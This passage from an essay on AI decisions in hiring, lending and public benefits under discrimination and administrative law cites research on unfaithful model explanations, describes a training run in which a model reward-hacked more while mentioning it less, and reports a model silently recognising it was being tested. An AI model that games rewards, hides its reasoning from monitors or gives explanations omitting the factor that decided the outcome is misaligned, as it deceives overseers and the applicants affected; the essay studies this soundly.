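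Their method can only test factors that a researcher thinks of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search, using language models for much of the work. It tests each candidate factor on 1,336 of Karvonen and Marks's résumé inputs, 2,500 invented loan applications and a set of university admissions decisions. It counts the decisions that change when the factor does and checks whether they change more often in one direction. Testing many factors will produce some false alarms by chance, so it also requires stronger evidence than a single test would. It found factors that shifted the decisions but that the reasoning largely left out, although a factor could appear in up to about 30 per cent of the explanations and still count as unmentioned.

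### Lending decisions

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used four small open models to make 267,936 assessments of real mortgage applications. It compared versions of the same application that placed the property in a mostly white or a minority neighbourhood. When a model refused both versions, it gave more reasons, and different ones, for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version. This happened even with a model whose decisions showed almost no gap between the two neighbourhoods.

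A court applying but-for causation would see nothing wrong with those refusals, because the result was the same in either neighbourhood. But the lists of reasons differed. The applicant's finances were identical in both versions, so any difference must have come from the neighbourhood or from random variation, and random variation would not consistently produce longer lists for one type of neighbourhood. A lender that copied these lists into its notices would be telling applicants in minority neighbourhoods about faults that it did not mention to applicants with the same finances elsewhere, and an audit that compared only approval rates would miss this.

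### When training penalises the reasons

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a training penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

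Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that during training, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

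This was one small run, and the model never became part of a product, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But Google also did a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause.

A rule that punishes improper reasons only when somebody states them can hide those reasons without removing them. Suppose a lender tests ten models and rejects any whose reasoning mentions an applicant's sex. The model it keeps may ignore sex, or may use sex without mentioning it, and the lender cannot tell which from the reasoning alone. Employers have likewise learned since *Price Waterhouse* to keep such reasons out of writing. Few partners would now write that a female candidate should take "a course at charm school," as one did in that case.

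Google's answer is to avoid penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. A court cannot fully do the same, because it has to let employees use an employer's admissions as evidence against the employer. But it can make liability depend on whether the forbidden factor influenced the decision, so that a decision-maker's only benefit from staying silent is that the influence becomes harder to prove.

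### Reading a model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also looked inside the models. They fed each one texts that differed in the race or sex of the people described, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, a kind of scale on which the model's activations for white and Black candidates tend to fall in different places. The researchers then moved every candidate to the midpoint of that scale while the model was running. If v is an activation, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the new activation is

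v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If white candidates average 4 on this scale and Black candidates average 2, the formula gives everyone a 3 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Pope and Sydnor's method for credit scores similarly gives every applicant the average value for group membership.

The gaps in interview rates shrank to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually to below 1. The change also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This is better evidence than finding race somewhere in the activations, because removing the information changed the decisions. General ability declined little, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. But the method requires direct access to the model, so the researchers could apply it only to open models.

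Finding a characteristic inside a model proves much less. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports latent racial bias in models whose loan approvals were practically identical for typically Black and typically white names, after controlling for income, loan size and other details.

A newer technique translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognized that it was being tested without writing this. They can also include a user's sex or occupation, inferred from context. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions,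 the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

Models' written reasoning may be getting less informative, which makes it pressing to know how far to trust tools that translate their activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, and Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

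### People misreport their reasons too

A fair assessment of these failures should compare models with people. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They cited the quality of the stockings, and nearly all denied that position could have affected their choice when the researchers asked.

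*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) describes an experiment that more closely resembles a legal dispute. Male students chose a manager for a construction company. The two leading candidates were a man and a woman, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the man was better educated, most students chose him and tended to stress education. When the woman was better educated, fewer than half chose her, and education seemed to matter less. Each student could have given a respectable reason for his choice. Turpin and colleagues saw a very similar pattern when they swapped the evidence.

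The experiments show that replacing a model with a manager does not guarantee an employer faithful explanations, though the tasks were too different to establish whether people or models misreport more often. A manager can at least answer questions under oath, as Fox did about the humanities grants, and may remember something that is not in the file. But nobody can rerun a manager's decision as they can a model's.

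### What the evidence could prove in court

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to Grace, who is Black, and writes that her debts are too high for her income. She sues, and the court gives her expert the written reasoning and access to the model.

If the reasoning counts Grace's race against her, she has strong evidence, much like the partners' remarks about Ann Hopkins. If it does not mention race, that helps the bank very little, because the reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's tests never mentioned race either. Showing that the stated reason is false also helps Grace less than she might expect. *Reeves* lets a jury infer discrimination from an employer's lie, but that inference is much weaker here because a model can produce an unfaithful explanation for a harmless decision as easily as for a discriminatory one.

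Changing the inputs would give the court better evidence. If the model consistently approves the same application under a typically white name, Grace has good evidence that race was a but-for cause. Her expert can also test the bank's notice by lowering the debts on her application. If the model still refuses her at every level of debt, debt probably did not drive the refusal, and the bank may have broken its duty to give the true reasons even if race had nothing to do with it. As with Clara's application, the expert might have to change two factors together to be sure.

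The model's activations could show that it had inferred Grace's race from her file, even though no field recorded it. That would defeat a claim that the model had no information about her race, but it would not prove that race affected the refusal. To test that, the expert would have to neutralise the information, as Karvonen and Marks did, and see whether the refusal became an approval.

The bank would probably object to evidence of this kind. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable, and they may ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it. Grace only has to show that her case is more likely true than not, so a method too weak to be a company's main safeguard can still be useful as one piece of evidence. But a judge would have good reason to exclude an English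 translation of the activations if nothing else supported it. Her expert could still use the translation to decide which inputs to change when testing the system, and present the test results instead.

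## What these rules imply for governing AI decisions

Legislators can regulate AI decisions by copying four kinds of rule from older law. They can ban certain inputs, compare results across groups, check whether a forbidden factor changes the result, or require a person responsible for the decision to give the true reasons for it.

| Rule | Older doctrine | What it catches | What it misses | Evidence it needs |
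|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban certain inputs | Disparate treatment; the prohibited bases in credit law | Open use of sex, race and so on, even when it improves accuracy | Proxies, and traits that a model infers from other data | A list of the model's inputs |
| Compare results across groups | Disparate impact | Proxies, including those nobody intended | Biases that cancel out; the cause of a gap | Many people's results, and each person's group |
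| Check whether a forbidden factor changes the result | But-for causation; the same-decision defence | Hidden use of a factor, even against one person | Proxies that stay in place when the factor changes | The application, the exact model and permission to rerun it |
| Require true reasons from an accountable person | The *Chenery* rule; adverse action notices | Wrong data, irrelevant factors, decisions nobody considered | True reasons that hide a proxy | A record of what drove the decision and who adopted it |

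### One hiring model under all four rules

Suppose a delivery company wants drivers who will stay for at least a year. Half of its 1,000 applicants are women, and 200 of the women and 50 of the men have a gap of a year or more in their work history. Among men without a gap, 80 per cent would stay. A gap lowers the chance of staying by 4 percentage points. Being a woman lowers it by 10, mainly because the company announces shifts at short notice and women do more of the childcare.

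The company's model does not take sex as an input. It gives applicants without a gap a 76 per cent chance of staying and applicants with one a 68 per cent chance. The company interviews everybody above 70, so Helen, who has a gap, gets no interview. Both predictions are accurate on average, but the gap itself accounts for only 4 of the 8 points between them. The other 4 reflect sex, because women make up 80 per cent of the applicants with gaps and only 40 per cent of the rest.

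A ban on using sex does not help her, because the model already does not use it. The legislature could ban the use of employment gaps too, but in a realistic model with hundreds of inputs, the weight would probably shift to another input, such as part-time work.

Comparing results does reveal the problem, because the company interviews 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. Under the 1978 federal guidelines on testing, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate usually counts as evidence of disparate impact, and 60 is two-thirds of 90. The company would defend itself by proving that gaps predict leaving, which they do. Helen's best reply is to propose an alternative. Pope and Sydnor's method removes the 4 borrowed points and scores applicants without a gap at 75 per cent and those with one at 71, so she would get an interview. So would the 50 men with gaps,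 whom the original model scored at 68 although 76 per cent of them would have stayed. The company could also announce its shifts earlier.

As with Clara's application, the result of a rerun depends on how the auditor does it. If he changes only Helen's sex, her score stays at 68. If he retrains the model with everyone's sex included and then neutralises that variable, as Pope and Sydnor do, her score rises to 71 and the decision changes. A law that relies on reruns has to specify which kind to use.

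Under a duty to give reasons, Helen would receive a letter that correctly cites the 18-month gap in her employment, but she would not learn that half of the penalty comes from how often other women leave.

The example suits a comparison of results, but another model might take 5 points off every woman and add 5 for a certificate that more women hold. If the two effects balanced, men and women would get interviews at the same rate, and only checking the list of inputs or rerunning the model would reveal the deduction.

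### Is an accurate result enough?

The argument for judging AI by results alone starts with evidence that models' written reasons often leave out the deciding factor. Regulators can measure how often a model is right, and for which groups, without relying on its explanations. Accuracy can also do people a lot of good. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in New York, where an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could in principle let judges jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have gained most, and defendants released because of the algorithm would have little reason to object that nobody could explain it to them.

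This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the model predicts the right thing. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s trained a program on its past admissions. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. It was accurate only in that it chose the people the staff would have chosen.

The argument also assumes that somebody can keep checking whether the decisions are accurate. The delivery company interviews nobody with a gap, so it will never learn whether the 68 per cent figure is still right. If it started announcing shifts earlier, people with gaps might become its most loyal drivers, but the company would have no record of it.

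Errors may also fall mostly on one group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a 2016 analysis of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. In that analysis, the program was right 61 per cent of the time, but Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher risk and then not reoffend.

Equalising error rates can conflict with another reasonable test of fairness, that a score should mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those with a high score reoffend and 20 per cent of those with a low score do. A score then means the same thing in both groups. But if 500 people in group A score high and only 100 in group B do, the error rates differ. In group A, 200 of the 600 people who do not reoffend get a high score, or 33 per cent. In group B, 40 of 760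 do, or 5 per cent. Adjusting the scores to equalise those percentages will normally make a high score mean different things in the two groups. Anyone writing a law that tests outcomes therefore has to choose between the two tests on grounds other than statistics.

American courts have also refused to let good overall figures excuse an unfair step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and almost 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a higher share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, and argued that this answered any complaint. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals. Good results are an even weaker excuse for government decisions, since the officials who cancelled the humanities grants would have acted unlawfully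 even with a classifier that made no errors.

### Is discrimination by a model easier to prove?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to detect in a model's decisions than in a manager's, because an investigator with access to the model can rerun it on a changed application, whereas a manager may lie about his reasons or not know them.

They also distinguish the *screener*, the model that scores applicants, from the *trainer*, the program that builds it. The trainer's settings show which outcome the company chose to predict and which data it supplied, so an investigator can trace a gap between groups to a particular human choice. An investigator at the delivery company would find that it had chosen to predict who stays for a year, and could ask how much its work shifts explain why women leave.

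All this depends on companies storing every component, including the training data, and making it available for testing. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

*Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on hiring software, suggests that the warning was justified. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He sued in 2023, and more than 15,000 people have since joined his claim of age discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked Judge Rita Lin on November 10, 2026 to break up that group. Workday says that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs'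 expert did not analyse age, because the data from the lawsuit did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A useful comparison would set older applicants' success rate against younger applicants' at each kind of employer, but nobody can calculate those rates without knowing the applicants' ages.

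Kleinberg and colleagues are right about what a model makes possible, but an applicant benefits only if someone has kept the records and a court can get them.

The case also concerns who is responsible when one company builds a model and another uses it. Title VII covers an employer's agents, and in 2024 Lin let Mobley's claims proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that its customers configure the tools and their recruiters decide whom to reject. A June 2026 ruling also let claims under California law continue because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. None of these rulings decides whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

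Workday's defence resembles the one that SCHUFA, the German credit scoring company, tried in the EU's Court of Justice. If Workday's defence succeeds completely, applicants can sue only the employers, who may know very little about how the scores work.

### Are people owed reasons whatever the result?

Helen might say that the company owes her a reason even if every possible system would have rejected her. On this view, people hold power over others for certain purposes, and those affected by a decision cannot tell whether it served those purposes unless someone explains it. A correct result is not enough to show that it did, because careless or corrupt officials also get many cases right.

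This argument is persuasive for the state, because Congress gives agencies power for particular purposes and people cannot go to a different benefits office if they are treated badly. It is less persuasive for a private employer. Nobody delegated power to the delivery company, and Helen could turn down its job offer without giving a reason. Congress requires lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected, but American employers generally have no such duty.

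The difference shrinks when many employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 6 in a million. If they all use the same model with the same settings, that chance is 30 per cent, and applying elsewhere does not help her. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, although they do not all use the disputed features or configure them alike. A model that controlled entry to an occupation would have nearly as much power as a public authority, and the case for making its users give reasons would be nearly as strong as it is for a public authority.

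The argument also requires the reasons to be true. A fluent letter that omits the deciding factor does not help Helen judge how the company used its power, and may discourage her from asking. So when there is a duty to give reasons, someone needs to check that they are true. For example, a regulator could sample the letters and rerun the model to see whether the stated factors made a difference.

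### What legislators have chosen

New AI laws mostly rely on notices, explanations and human review. Colorado's 2024 AI act went further by requiring businesses to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court temporarily blocked it on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On May 14, the governor signed a replacement that focuses on notice.

Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care or public services. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the business must give the person affected a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review.

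The act itself does not give an applicant the principal reasons for a refusal, which American lenders already have to provide. She can learn the system's role and the types and sources of data it used, but only the human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind its output.

The definition of human review is better. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". This is close to the Supreme Court's rule in *Morgan* that "the one who decides must hear".

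Colorado also requires courts in state discrimination cases to divide fault between the system's developer and the business that used it, and neither can use a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to. But only the attorney general can enforce the notice duties, normally after giving the business 60 days to fix a violation. Businesses must keep records for three years, but the act's examples are version numbers and change logs, not training data, so Helen's expert might learn exactly which version rejected her and still be unable to run it.

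The act's detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that businesses need at least twelve months to prepare. The attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" does not satisfy him. The privacy group EPIC and two allies want stronger rules. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

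California's regulations on automated decisions take effect on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that decide without real human involvement. The regulations don't apply if a person who understands the system's output reviews it alongside other information and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must explain how the system used someone's information and offer either an opt-out or a human appeal.

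In California, a hiring tool is exempt from that last requirement if it assesses only ability to do the job and does so without unlawful discrimination, so a good enough result can replace a procedure. The delivery company might not qualify, because its model predicts who will stay rather than who can drive.

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, applies even when a human takes part in the decision.

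It is unclear whether the right to an explanation already applies. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while the right is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe advises that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates, which would mean the right began on August 2, 2026. But the definition of a high-risk system is in one of the postponed sections, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the main rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so an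 old hiring model could remain exempt for years.

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to compare results by allowing more companies and public bodies to use specially protected data, such as data on race and health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

Britain relaxed its law with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, but they must tell the person, let her respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. Sex does not count as sensitive data, so Helen would have to rely mainly on the Equality Act.

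### Is it a double standard?

Recruiters often misreport their reasons, yet they are still allowed to recruit. If the law holds models to a stricter standard, some employers will go back to human judgment, which may be less accurate and more biased and usually leaves fewer records. Zuiderveen Borgesius similarly notes that it matters whether we compare an algorithm with real people, who sometimes discriminate, or with ideal people who never do.

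The objection is valid for some rules. If a prejudiced manager in Colorado rejects an applicant on instinct, the applicant will get no notice, because no automated system influenced the decision. A company could escape the act by switching off a fair model and letting that manager decide everything.

The objection is much weaker against discrimination law, which already applies the same ban to human and AI decisions. Title VII forbids an employer to reject women because of their sex, whether a recruiter or a model screens the applicants. Only the available evidence differs, because a court can have a model's decision rerun but not a recruiter's, though it would surely want to rerun the recruiter's if it could.

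Scale is another reason to check models more carefully. A recruiter who sees 500 people a year and wrongly rejects 1 in 100 of them harms five people. A model that screens a million people with the same error rate harms 10,000, and the people it harms are likely to resemble each other. But its developer can correct one model much more easily than anyone could retrain the 2,000 recruiters needed to see that many people in a year.

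### Where the comparison with older law breaks down

The ban on disparate treatment depends largely on why a decision-maker acted. Courts have no settled way of finding a purpose in a model, though they can still look for one in the people who build or use it. But a director who learns how few women the delivery company's model selects, and keeps it because it is accurate, would probably not be liable for intentional discrimination, like the lender that knowingly keeps the four extra points on thin files. To cover the director's choice, a legislature would need a rule about effects, or a specific ban on keeping a known proxy when an equally good alternative exists.

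Older law also tends to correct one decision at a time. If an agency's model refused 20,000 people on a faulty ground, sending back only the cases of those who sued would leave out nearly everyone. A better remedy would be to correct the model, rerun all 20,000 applications and reopen every case in which the result changed. Discrimination law allows group lawsuits for this kind of problem, but Workday argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether the company acted as an employer's agent. If the court agrees, applicants may have to prove the same facts about one piece of software thousands of times.

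The ability to rerun a decision changes the law of evidence most, but the business or its vendor controls the model and may have since replaced it. The business should therefore bear the burden of proof. If it cannot produce the version that made the decision, the court should presume that the forbidden factor changed the result. Employers must already prove the same-decision defence under Title VII, so this would be a modest extension, though it would be harsh on a small firm whose vendor deleted the model.

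### Matching the rule to the decision

When the state makes a decision, the first requirement should be that an accountable official gives the true reasons for it. She may use a model's score, but even if the score is accurate, she should have to give grounds that she understands and can defend. Comparisons across groups are a necessary second check, because an honest official can adopt a reason without noticing that it is a proxy for a protected trait.

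Critics reasonably object that individual review of every case would be hopeless for an agency that handles millions of claims. Officials would approve whatever the model produced, and people would wait longer for their benefits. The agency can instead adopt the model's criteria as a regulation, after publishing its reasons and inviting comments, and keep individual review for people who ask for it.

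Lending has better data than most fields, since lenders know whether their customers repaid. The duty to give true reasons is worth keeping because it helps people correct errors. Regulators should test those reasons by rerunning a sample of refusals. They should also compare results across groups, which would require letting lenders collect more data on race and sex. The CFPB takes nearly the opposite view and has ended liability for discriminatory effects under its own rules.

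In hiring, the first step should be to compare results across groups, because models' written reasons seem especially unreliable there. A gap should require the employer to show what its model predicts, how accurately it does so, and why the employer did not use a less harmful model with nearly the same accuracy. The gap alone should not prove a violation. Rerunning the model can then help resolve individual claims.

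Opponents object, as the mortgage bankers in New Jersey did, that such a rule pushes businesses to balance their results by race or sex. The opponents would instead ban certain inputs and otherwise require proof of intent. Their objection is strong against a law that penalizes the gap itself, because the delivery company could close the gap most easily by adding points for women. It is weaker against a law that only requires the company to remove the 4 borrowed points.

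Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems and has only postponed the problem. Zuiderveen Borgesius favors rules for each sector over general ones, and the differences between discrimination law, administrative law and credit rules support him. A single statute like Colorado's is simpler for businesses to follow, but it gives much the same notice to a rejected driver, who can apply elsewhere, and a family refused public benefits, who cannot.
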